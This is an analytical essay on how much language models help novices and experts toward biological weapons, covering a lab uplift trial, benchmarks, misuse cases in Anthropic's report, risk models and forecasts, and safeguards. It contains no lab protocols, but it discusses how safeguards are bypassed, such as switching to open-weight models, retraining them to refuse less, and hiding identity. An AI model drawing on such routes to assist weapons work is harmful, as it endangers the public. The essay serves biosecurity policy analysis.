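Active Site chose its models partly because they did well on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, but the people using them gained little or nothing on the main outcome. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models of about the same age became several times more accurate at answering questions on paper or a computer.

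Tacit knowledge is the most obvious explanation for the difference. *From Protocol to Pipette* concludes from the two studies that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. But the commentary appeared in March 2026, eight months before the reanalysis found that much of the difficulty in assembling DNA was mental.

The pattern across tasks also fits the tacit-knowledge explanation badly. Among the core tasks, the model group had its clearest advantage in growing cells. Under that explanation, a text-based model should help least with this task, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. More than half of the control group also succeeded at it without a teacher. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that people need direct mentorship for such work. However, the high success rate made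 a benefit easier to detect on this task than on the others, so the models may have helped just as much on those without a detectable difference.

Both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so demonstration still seems to matter. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so general disappointment with hard work probably doesn't fully explain the change.

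Another explanation is that novices didn't get the models' best answers. Experts write benchmark questions, and they know which details to include. In the trial, people with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Forty per cent never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong.

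People who used the models more didn't succeed significantly more often at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more use doesn't simply bring more success. The evidence is weak, because the estimated odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. People also weren't assigned to heavy or light use, and anyone whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit.

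These findings suggest that benchmark scores overstate how much models helped novices in 2025, for three reasons. The models were wrong about some things the tests didn't cover, their users weren't experts, and even people with workable designs often failed at the lab work. A better model could correct the errors and make users' inexperience less of a problem, since it might ask for missing information. It would probably do less to prevent failures in the lab.

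### What the trial left out

Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, so they didn't have to set up a workplace or acquire anything. An attacker would have to do both, probably in secret. Participants also attempted the core tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. Some tasks, particularly assembling DNA, were simpler than in real life, and Active Site says the harmless virus is generally considered easier to build than influenza.

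Because of these omissions, the roughly 5% of participants who finished the core tasks might not have been able to make a dangerous virus. The trial shows only that they could do parts of the laboratory work under favourable conditions.

Omitting stages makes everyone's success rate look higher, but it could make the ratio between the groups' rates look either larger or smaller. A model might be of little use for obtaining equipment or hiding a project, in which case a trial of the whole process would find that it helped less. But it might be more useful for planning and for connecting one stage to the next, which the trial didn't measure.

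Other conditions made the task harder than it would be for a determined attacker. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, weren't allowed to study or use their assigned tools between sessions, and couldn't ask another person for help. A real attacker might work for months and keep trying after a volunteer would have quit. Participants with models had generally got further by the end of the trial. If it had run for six months, the gap might have widened as more of them finished, or closed as the control group caught up.

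Both groups also had to do all the physical work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* points out that a novice could instead design an experiment with a model and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this. Handing over the physical work would avoid much of the difficulty that novices had at the bench, but it would involve other people, who might notice what the work was for.

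### Newer models and later trials

One of the people who ran the Active Site trial says in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had released even newer models.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They say this suggests that a new trial could find greater uplift. That is plausible for assembling DNA, where wrong advice clearly hindered participants, but nobody will know until novices try the task with a newer model. Even if a model answers correctly in a test, a beginner may not ask the right question, believe the answer or follow it properly.

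Developers and researchers have built benchmarks closer to laboratory work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) matched or outperformed biologists with doctorates on well-documented computer-based tasks. This supports the claim that newer models would handle the design step better.

Models do less well on work that calls for more judgement. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out how to adapt published laboratory methods, using 149 changes that scientists made during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Scientists routinely adapt methods, and these scores suggest that models in 2026 still often give incomplete or wrong advice about how to do it.

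OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, describes a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because earlier tests often used images chosen for scientific papers, which may be much clearer than what people see in a laboratory. A novice whose experiment has failed has to interpret the less clear evidence. But none of these benchmarks includes novices, so they can measure only whether the advice has improved.

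The UK AI Security Institute has tested laboratory work as well as advice. Transformer quotes its 2025 report as saying that, in internal studies, "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. The statement gives no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet. In Active Site's trial, novices without a model also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, so the institute's finding doesn't show how often novices succeed because of the model.

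No one appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, partly because of the cost. The METR post puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, less than its figure of $2.9 million for the benchmark LAB-Bench. Finding people able to run the trial was harder than funding it, since four people had to work on it full-time for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

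The post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model between trials. The Los Alamos team recommended something similar. If a trial showed that a model on sale helped novices more than expected, the company could strengthen its safeguards. It couldn't do that for a model whose weights people had already downloaded, so a trial of an open-weight model would have to take place before release to be of much use.

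## Whether novices, trained biologists or organised programmes gain most

Active Site and Los Alamos both recruited people who were new to laboratory work, so their trials can't show how much a model would help a laboratory professional. The trials tested the right group if the danger comes mainly from untrained people. But if it comes from trained biologists or organised programmes, a company could find little uplift among novices and then release a model that helps a more capable attacker a great deal.

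### The argument for studying novices

Untrained people far outnumber biologists. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. A country of 300 million would have about 300 such people, but a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would have less than a one-in-five chance of including one. If a lack of skill is all that stops the 300, a model that gives untrained people that skill would create many more potential attackers than a model that helps only biologists.

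*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits. Its author thinks many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. On this view, governments and companies should concentrate on keeping the means from people with few resources, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The national security specialists surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology partly agree. According to Bettelheim and Owens, the specialists see lower barriers for less-skilled actors as AI's chief threat, though they also named states.

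The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the example assumes that biologists are as likely as anyone else to want to kill. If Amodei is right that skill and the wish to kill rarely go together, the gap between the groups is even wider. But the 300 matter only if they would choose disease as a weapon and keep at difficult work for months. Most known attackers were not novices, but that may be because a lack of skill stopped everyone else, as Amodei argues.

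Developers first designed their safeguards with novices in mind. Anthropic explains in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it aimed their safeguards mostly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

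### What a trained person can do with the same answer

A trained biologist needs less help than a novice, asks more precise questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. A molecular biologist would probably have caught many of the design mistakes that held back novices in Active Site's trial, and would already have practised the physical work.

A model can raise a novice's score by a larger ratio than an expert's and still leave only the expert likely to succeed. Suppose a project succeeds only if ten independent decisions are all right. With the internet alone, a novice gets each one right 30% of the time and an expert 80% of the time. A model raises these figures to 60% and 95%. The novice's chance of getting all ten right is then about 0.6%, and the expert's is about 60%.

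| | Average score, internet only | Average score, with model | All ten right, internet only | All ten right, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 60% | 0.0006% | 0.6% |
| Expert | 80% | 95% | 11% | 60% |

The novice's average score doubles, while the expert's rises by less than a fifth. The novice's chance of getting everything right rises about a thousandfold but remains below 1 in 100, while the expert's rises from about 1 in 9 to more than 1 in 2. Reporting only the ratio of average scores in a safety test would make the model look much more helpful to the novice than to the expert.

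Trained biologists are experts in only part of biology, so bad advice can still mislead them. Models misled some of the trained biologists in Esvelt's 2025 study. A model may help a virologist little with a technique they have used for years, but a lot with a related one.

The people who gain most may therefore be those with some biology training. Someone with a biology degree and good practical lab skills might lack just one technique, or not know why a particular step keeps failing. A novice would face that obstacle and dozens of others. The success of general biologists in Anthropic's plant-disease exercise fits this idea but can't confirm it, because the exercise had no comparison group.

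Another reason to study trained people is that they may be able to use a model's new abilities before novices can, in which case uplift among experts would give an early warning. A company that waits until novices succeed may find that more capable people have had the same help for a year or more. Experts could plausibly benefit first from help that is good enough to finish a dangerous project, but this is less plausible for basic instruction, where novices gain first because experts don't need it.

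Expert uplift may also appear too early to be of much use as a warning. Developers want models to speed up biologists' work, so they will see this uplift in any model that succeeds commercially. A company that restricted every model that helped experts would have to restrict its best research tools. To be more selective, it would need to show that a model also helps with harmful work, which is much harder to test than whether biologists work faster.

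### Many weak actors or a few powerful ones

Before chatbots became part of the dispute, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked in *Who Should We Fear More* whether the many actors with few resources or the few with great power pose the greater biological threat. They used a simple mathematical model in which an actor must complete a chain of independent steps.

The model has two assumptions. The first is that actors' power follows a power-law distribution, so weak actors are very common and powerful ones very rare. The second is that the chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for the strongest. As in Olvera's calculation, every extra step lowers an actor's chance of completing the whole chain.

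In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson found that if a biological event occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But they also found that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source when an attack requires fewer steps.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors, each with a 10% chance at any step, and ten powerful ones, each with a 90% chance. If all of them tried once, these are the numbers we would expect to finish:

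| Steps in the chain | Weak actors who finish | Powerful actors who finish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 4.8 |

With three steps, the weak actors' numbers still outweigh their lack of skill. With four, they no longer do.

A language model could change these odds by making steps easier or by removing them. If it doubled the weak actors' chance of success at each of the seven steps, from 10% to 20%, the expected number who finish would be 128 times higher, but still only about 0.13. If it did four of the seven steps for them, ten weak actors would be expected to finish, more than in the powerful group with the same help. Novices therefore become the main concern if models do whole steps for them, but are much less of a concern if models only explain each step better.

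This reasoning depends heavily on the steps being about equally hard. If one step is far harder than the rest, removing the easy ones barely helps. For a novice, the hardest step is probably physical, and a chatbot can't do it. Everyone in the example also tries to carry out an attack, whereas a government with a capable laboratory may not want to release anything. The order might reverse again if the number of people who could succeed were multiplied by the share who would try.

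### The laboratory trial nobody has published

Trained biologists, whom many people consider the most dangerous group, have written better plans with a model than without one. But nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether a model also helps them with practical laboratory work.

Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices, partly because experts are hard to compare. Active Site could treat its novices as roughly interchangeable because none had much relevant experience. But two experts, such as someone three years past a doctorate who grows cells every day and a professor with twenty years in virology, would perform very differently on the same task. In a small trial, chance could easily put most of the stronger people in one group.

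A crossover trial would reduce this problem by comparing each biologist with themselves. Each would do two different tasks of similar difficulty, one with the internet alone and one with a model as well. Half would use the model first, so that practice on the first task didn't favour either condition. Zhang and colleagues had ten novices alternate in a similar way when answering questions, but laboratory projects take much longer and are hard to match for difficulty.

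Researchers would also need to measure the time experts saved or the number of failed attempts, rather than whether they succeeded, because many experts would complete an ordinary task without a model. A harder task would leave more room for improvement, but it would be closer to real weapons work, so a harmless substitute would be harder to find.

The control group would also need realistic help. Active Site didn't let participants ask other people for advice, which is sensible when the aim is to isolate the effect of a model. But experts who get stuck usually ask a colleague, so a trial of experts with the same rule would overstate how much the model adds, except for an attacker who has to work alone.

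### Software that used to need a specialist

Biological design tools usually take considerable expertise to use, so they are a good test of whether models can replace training. An AI agent might choose and run such a tool for someone without that expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that the combination may produce abilities that testers would miss if they examined the agent and the tool separately. It thinks the combination could make misuse more accessible and more sophisticated, which would help both novices and experts.

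At RAND, Lee and colleagues tested seven models released between February and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three that anyone can download. They first asked the models which software suited a particular job. Six of the seven models scored above 80% when they could choose from a list, and all of them did slightly worse when they had to name a program themselves. Scores fell further when the question described a research project and the model had to work out what kind of tool the project needed. Refusals explain part of that fall, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

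Lee and colleagues then had the models operate two tools without supervision. The models showed some ability, but most couldn't do it every time. Failures often came from mishandled data or other mistakes in working alone. The leading closed models also refused many requests, or their filters blocked the work, especially when it involved viral proteins. The downloadable models refused much less often and did about as well as the closed ones on the plain questions about which tool to use, so refusals are a weak barrier for anyone willing to switch to them.

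Lee and colleagues wrote several versions of the instructions with increasing amounts of biological detail, to imitate users who knew more. The extra detail helped on some tasks but not reliably, and on one task many models seemed to do worse with it. The researchers conclude that even someone with deep biological knowledge may find it hard to predict what an agent needs to be told. This weakens the claim that experts will get more out of models because they ask better questions, at least where the main difficulty is running software.

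An expert might still have an advantage after the first instruction. Nobody intervened during these tests, and many attempts followed a reasonable approach until a single mistake ruined them. Lee and colleagues think small corrections from a person along the way could make the agents much more reliable. Many of the mistakes involved code and data, so that person might need programming skill more than expertise in virology.

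The study doesn't measure uplift, because it had no human participants. The researchers installed the software beforehand and didn't check whether any resulting design would work. They note that scientists have to filter such designs and test them in a laboratory, and may need to change the promising ones further. Enikos describes a project in which a specialised model generated hundreds of thousands of genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, of which 16 led to working viruses. An agent that runs the software lets a novice reach the laboratory stage sooner, but a trained biologist is much better prepared for the testing and changes that follow.

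### What an organised programme might gain

A state programme already employs experts, so it has less need of basic instruction. It might use a model to save time or to fill in for a specialist it can't recruit. A model that could advise on several specialties could also ease the secrecy problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, because fewer people would need to know about the project. But it couldn't supply the hands-on experience of the specialists it replaced, or get the remaining staff to cooperate.

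Some evidence of models replacing staff comes from conventional weapons work. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers while developing guided weapons. The group assigned different roles to several copies of the model. It test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed. Its members already had hardware and engineering knowledge, so they resembled a small programme more than a lone amateur.

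The same report also has evidence for the other side, from computer hacking. Anthropic says individuals have attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required several skilled operators a year earlier. But hacking happens almost entirely on computers, so a model can carry out most of the steps itself. Biology still has steps that someone must do by hand, which may be why the same models haven't yet had as visible an effect there.

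### Five groups of scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's report also describes the five cases of suspicious biological research but withholds the names of the institutions, countries and specific agents involved.

| Case | Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virus research planned for a military institute | Blocked help with a funding application, but editorial help on later papers got through |
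| 2 | Experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | Virus research at a state-linked laboratory | Let the funding application through |
| 4 | A collection of venom molecules, with drug development as the stated goal | Let most of the work through |
| 5 | Redesigned toxins, as part of a national research programme | Let most of the work through |

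The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Some details are suspicious. In the first case, civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. In the fifth, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. But all the research also had peaceful uses, such as developing vaccines or painkillers.

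Wain-Hobson treats the users' concealment as a sign that they were not conscientious researchers. The concealment is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Anthropic doesn't offer its service in the regions where they worked. Any scientist there who wanted to use Claude, even to correct the English in a paper, would have had to hide their location.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, went further than Anthropic. In the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He may be right about some of them. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive, so a scientist's good intentions don't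 show that a programme is peaceful. But the same reasoning could make almost any state-funded virology look like weapons work. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, and most were ordinary civilian science.

The five cases can't be used to measure uplift, because nobody knows what these scientists would have achieved without Claude. In the second case, Anthropic estimated that the help was mainly clerical, covering data analysis and study planning. In the third, Claude drafted a funding application in about an hour. That probably saved days of writing, but the scientists would still have to win the funding and do the experiments. They already had the training and laboratories that a novice lacks.

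Anthropic presents its cases of scientists using Claude for possible biological weapons work as examples of how people use its models, and says they are not evidence that Claude is currently giving uplift to an imminent threat. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports the company as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic uses that phrase about evaluations of its models.

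The cases show that trained scientists in state-linked institutions want these models enough to go to some trouble to get them. In the first case, the operator of the service the researchers used returned within days of being banned. But people will also go to some trouble for a good editing tool, so this persistence doesn't show that Claude improved the science.

The absence of novices from the five cases also doesn't mean that novices are a smaller danger. Anthropic chose notable examples and deliberately reported users whose requests looked harmless individually. It sees openly malicious requests as a sign that a user isn't very sophisticated, and expects its safeguards to stop most of them. A novice who asked directly for help with a weapon would therefore probably have been refused and left out of this part of Anthropic's report.

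The safeguards have had mixed results because they originally focused on novices. Anthropic says its filters let most of the toxin work through by design. A filter can block detailed questions about known weapons while stopping fairly few legitimate ones, since few people without training have a good reason to ask them. But when a trained biologist is working on something new, a dangerous request may be identical to a useful one.

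## From measured uplift to the chance of an attack

Suppose a trial shows that a language model doubles the share of novices who can do some piece of laboratory work. Anyone deciding whether that is too much uplift also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would fail for other reasons, and people who agree about every trial can still disagree about both.

### An attack in five stages

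The simplest way to get from uplift to risk is to multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each one succeeds, which gives the expected number of successful attacks. If an attempt has to get through several independent stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage.

In an invented example, an attack has five stages, and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is then 3.1% (0.5⁵).

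| Chance at each stage | Chance of getting through all five |
|---|---|
| 50% at all five | 3.1% |
| 75% at one, 50% at the others | 4.7% |
| 60% at all five | 7.8% |
| 1% at one, 50% at the others | 0.06% |
| 1% at one, 100% at the others | 1% |

A little help at every stage raises the total more than a lot of help at one stage, so a trial that covers only one stage could miss most of a model's effect.

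The last two rows illustrate the sceptics' argument. If novices succeed at one stage only 1% of the time, for instance because they lack manual skill, even perfect help with every other stage can't raise their overall chance of success above 1%. But help would matter most at that same stage. Raising its success rate from 1% to 5% would make the whole attack five times as likely to succeed, while perfecting a stage that already works half the time would only double the overall chance.

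If ten people tried over a decade, we would expect 0.31 successes at the starting rate and 0.78 with a 60% chance of success at every stage. The ratio is about 2.5 however many people try, as long as the model doesn't change that number. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a model multiplies the risk without knowing how many attackers exist. But they need that number to judge whether the increase matters. A 2.5-fold rise could turn an event expected once in 10,000 years into one expected once in 4,000 years, or an event expected once in 100 years into one expected once in 40.

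### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The stages of a real attack aren't independent, because a person who is good at one is often good at the others. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance of succeeding at each stage and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each stage is still 50%, but about 30% of attempts succeed, almost ten times as many as if the stages were independent.

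Active Site's laboratory trial shows the same effect. In its internet-only group, 55.3% of people grew the cells, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the harmless virus. Multiplying these rates gives 1.2%, yet 6.6% of the group completed all three tasks. The trial's design explains part of the gap, since people needed living cells before they could try to produce the virus. But multiplying the rates for just the two harder tasks still gives only 2.2%. Multiplying average success rates from separate studies will probably make attacks look harder than they are for the most able people.

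People can retry after failing, so their chance of success also depends on how long they persist. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate this. Of the attackers willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, he thinks about a third would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. A model would therefore raise the overall success rate much only if it helped people who give up within a few months, as well as the few who keep going.

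The forum post *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* suggests thinking of capability in terms of the time, money and effort a person would need, instead of as something a person has or lacks. This is a good answer to the objection that a terrorist could eventually learn everything from Google Scholar. If most attackers quit early, a model that saves them six months could change who succeeds without providing any new information.

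A model may also change how many people attempt a biological attack. Someone who would never have considered one might try if it looked easy. The number of attempts could also fall if people fear that the company running the model will notice their questions and report them. No uplift trial measures either effect, because the organisers recruit the participants and pay them to take part.

### An estimate for lone attackers

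Righetti, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has made the most detailed public attempt to estimate risk from uplift. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five who, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

His calculation multiplies six factors. The first three are the number of people with enough education and money, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and the share who could also manage the practical side without anyone stopping them. The other three are the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

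He then imagines a future model that, in a randomized trial, enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to complete the whole laboratory process for a complex virus within three months. The model also helps such people write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates before and after such a model arrives, assuming no new protections.

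| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The number of people who could succeed at both the laboratory work and the practical side rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people are in groups he thinks are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed his work and gave somewhat lower figures, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

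If we multiply out his central estimates, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk before the model is available, and science graduates account for about 60% afterwards. In his calculation, novices therefore become the main danger only if models help them far more than any published trial has found.

Part of the sevenfold rise comes from an assumption about motivation. Righetti doubled the share of people without biology doctorates who would try, reasoning that a better chance of success would attract more of them. Without that change, the risk would rise only about fourfold. His assumption is plausible, but he has no direct evidence for the size of the effect.

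The calculation gives one possible answer to how much uplift is meaningful. Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, the level of damage that OpenAI's safety policy counts as severe harm. By that standard, a gain of ten percentage points among science graduates would matter a great deal if the model also helped with planning.

The mid-2025 models in Active Site's trial probably fell short of that. The upper end of the confidence interval for its main result was a gain of 6.9 points, and its tasks were easier than the complete process Righetti describes. However, its participants had less time, and most had not yet graduated. Nobody has published a similar trial of a 2026 model.

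Righetti's estimates of the yearly risk with such a model range from 0.15% to almost 13%. The low end equals his central estimate of the risk without one. He leaves out states and larger groups, so he sees his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such models.

### What rare attacks say about the base rate

The number of people who try is the hardest factor to estimate. Successful biological attacks are very rare. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with such risks, told the publication Transformer that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. His answer was that "most people don't want to do terrorism" and that they're busy.

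Righetti looked for people who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of them seem to have had a science or engineering degree. A colleague reviewed individual cases and found about two graduates who might have switched to a contagious agent. From this, Righetti estimated one attempt a year for every 100 million science graduates.

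He then compared epidemic terrorism with better-documented kinds of violence. For every 10 million Americans, there is roughly one publicly known attempt a year to assassinate the president, about ten times the recorded rate of epidemic terrorism. He thinks epidemic terrorism is much rarer than these assassination attempts, but also that the records miss many attempts at it. His final estimate for science graduates lies between the two rates, with a range from a tenth of that estimate to ten times it.

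The records could be badly incomplete, as Inglesby's remarks about unknown plots suggest. Righetti found only about eight publicly known incidents in the United States this century involving one well-known toxin. Some of the experts he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually set out to use it, which is over 30 times the rate of publicly known incidents. But this estimate is for a toxin, so it is weak evidence of how many people want to start an epidemic.

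If there were 30 times as many attempts as we know of, but no more successful attacks, each attempt was a thirtieth as likely to succeed as the known attempts suggest. The expected number of attacks without a model would therefore stay the same. The hidden attempts would change the expected number with a model only if the model removed whatever had been stopping those people.

The absence of a successful epidemic attack, even over 25 years, is weak evidence about which of Righetti's two estimates of the yearly chance is right. If the yearly chance were 0.15%, we would have a 96% chance of seeing no attack in that time. If it were 1.05%, seven times as high, we would still have a 77% chance. The absence of an attack would be strong evidence only against much higher estimates.

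The historical average may also be a poor guide to future attacks if violent people copy one another, as Amodei argues. According to Righetti, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. One widely reported attempt to start an epidemic could similarly prompt others. But Righetti notes that the Covid-19 pandemic did not seem to make ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

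### What forecasters expected

Researchers can ask knowledgeable people for the final probability instead of estimating each factor. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts' median forecast was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

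Most participants expected AI to do this only after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. If we took the experts' answers literally, their estimate of the risk should then have been about 1.5%.

The institute's next survey doesn't support this. Parry and colleagues began it after August 2025, months after o3 was released, and the median forecaster again gave a 0.3% chance of a large outbreak in 2028. The two surveys asked different people, and the second also counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage. Still, the result suggests the 1.5% was a poor prediction of what forecasters would believe once a model passed the test. The first group may have expected a model that passed to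 be more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before Active Site released its results. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

The virologists overestimated the novices' success the most. They predicted success rates of 30% without a model and 40% with one, an increase of a third. The superforecasters predicted that models would double the rate, from 8% to 16%. The virologists were therefore further off about how hard the work is, but closer about how much the models would help. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance.

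Three months later, after seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small compared with how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The respondents' estimates were much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest this was because of the trial's results and because respondents saw each other's forecasts. Seeing others' forecasts makes the agreement less reassuring, since people may move towards the group's view without learning anything about the risk.

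The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of those without. This fivefold uplift roughly doubled their median estimate of the outbreak risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently thought much of the risk didn't depend on novices' laboratory skills.

One reason is that the survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak included accidents, such as laboratory leaks. Suppose 0.2 points of the original 0.3% came from accidents that the models didn't affect. The chance of a deliberate outbreak would then have risen fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%. If none of the original risk came from accidents, the chance of a deliberate outbreak would have risen only 2.3-fold. Parry and colleagues didn't ask about accidental and deliberate outbreaks separately, so nobody can tell which figure is closer to what the forecasters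 had in mind.

This also helps explain why Righetti estimates a sevenfold rise and the forecasters estimate a doubling. He counts only lone attackers, whom a model that helps novices would affect most, while the forecasters also include states and accidents. The two results are compatible, but anyone quoting either as the effect of AI on "biorisk" should say which risk they mean.

The forecasters didn't expect a fivefold uplift soon. They predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the models in the trial, but participants in the earlier study had underestimated how fast models would pass a virology test, so these past errors give no clear reason to adjust the figures up or down.

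### Safeguards and DNA screening

The risk from a commercial model also depends on how many attackers can get past its safeguards, which many uplift trials remove or weaken. In the five-stage example, suppose the model without safeguards raises the chance of success from 3.1% to 7.8%, but only one attacker in five can get past them. The average chance of success across all attackers is then about 4.1%.

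Other defences work on the physical stages. Many companies that make DNA to order check their customers and compare orders with known dangerous sequences. If screening cut the chance of success at one of the five stages by two-thirds, the overall chance would fall from 7.8% to 2.6%, which is below the rate without any model. With effective model safeguards as well, it would be about 1%. Screening would not affect an attacker who could avoid the screened stage, so its benefit depends on how many suppliers take part.

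The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected policy to prevent most of the added risk from AI. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, if developers also had to keep the weights of leading models private and protect their safeguards against tampering, and major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. These are opinions about imagined policies that no one has tested, but they suggest that even very large uplift need not raise the risk much if such policies are in place.

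Governments have not put all these measures in place. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center says that in the United States, safeguards on leading models are mostly voluntary and DNA screening rules don't cover the whole private market. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, who called model safeguards necessary but insufficient. They also favoured early detection and better preparation, because prevention can fail. In Righetti's calculation, detection and preparation would reduce either the chance that a release becomes an epidemic or the number of deaths if it does.

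ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a RAND report from August that proposes nine overlapping measures. The RAND analysts think cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a state programme can mostly get round such obstacles, so other countries have to deter it. They expect the hardest measures to take more than four years to build.

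The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). If she is right, governments may still have time to put in place the defences that take longer to build, though models could improve a great deal in four years.

### Open-weight models and a moving baseline

Safeguards protect much less once a comparable open-weight model is free to download, because users can retrain it to refuse less and the developer can't withdraw the copies.

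The five-stage example shows how this changes marginal risk. Suppose an attacker has a 3.1% chance of success with the internet alone, 4.7% with the best open model and 7.8% with a new closed model that has no safeguards. The new model's total uplift is 4.7 percentage points, but its marginal risk is the 3.1 points it adds beyond the open model. If a new open model then reaches 7.8%, the closed model's marginal risk falls to zero, although the attacker's chance of success is still 7.8%. Safeguards on the closed model would then do little to stop an attacker willing to switch to the open one.

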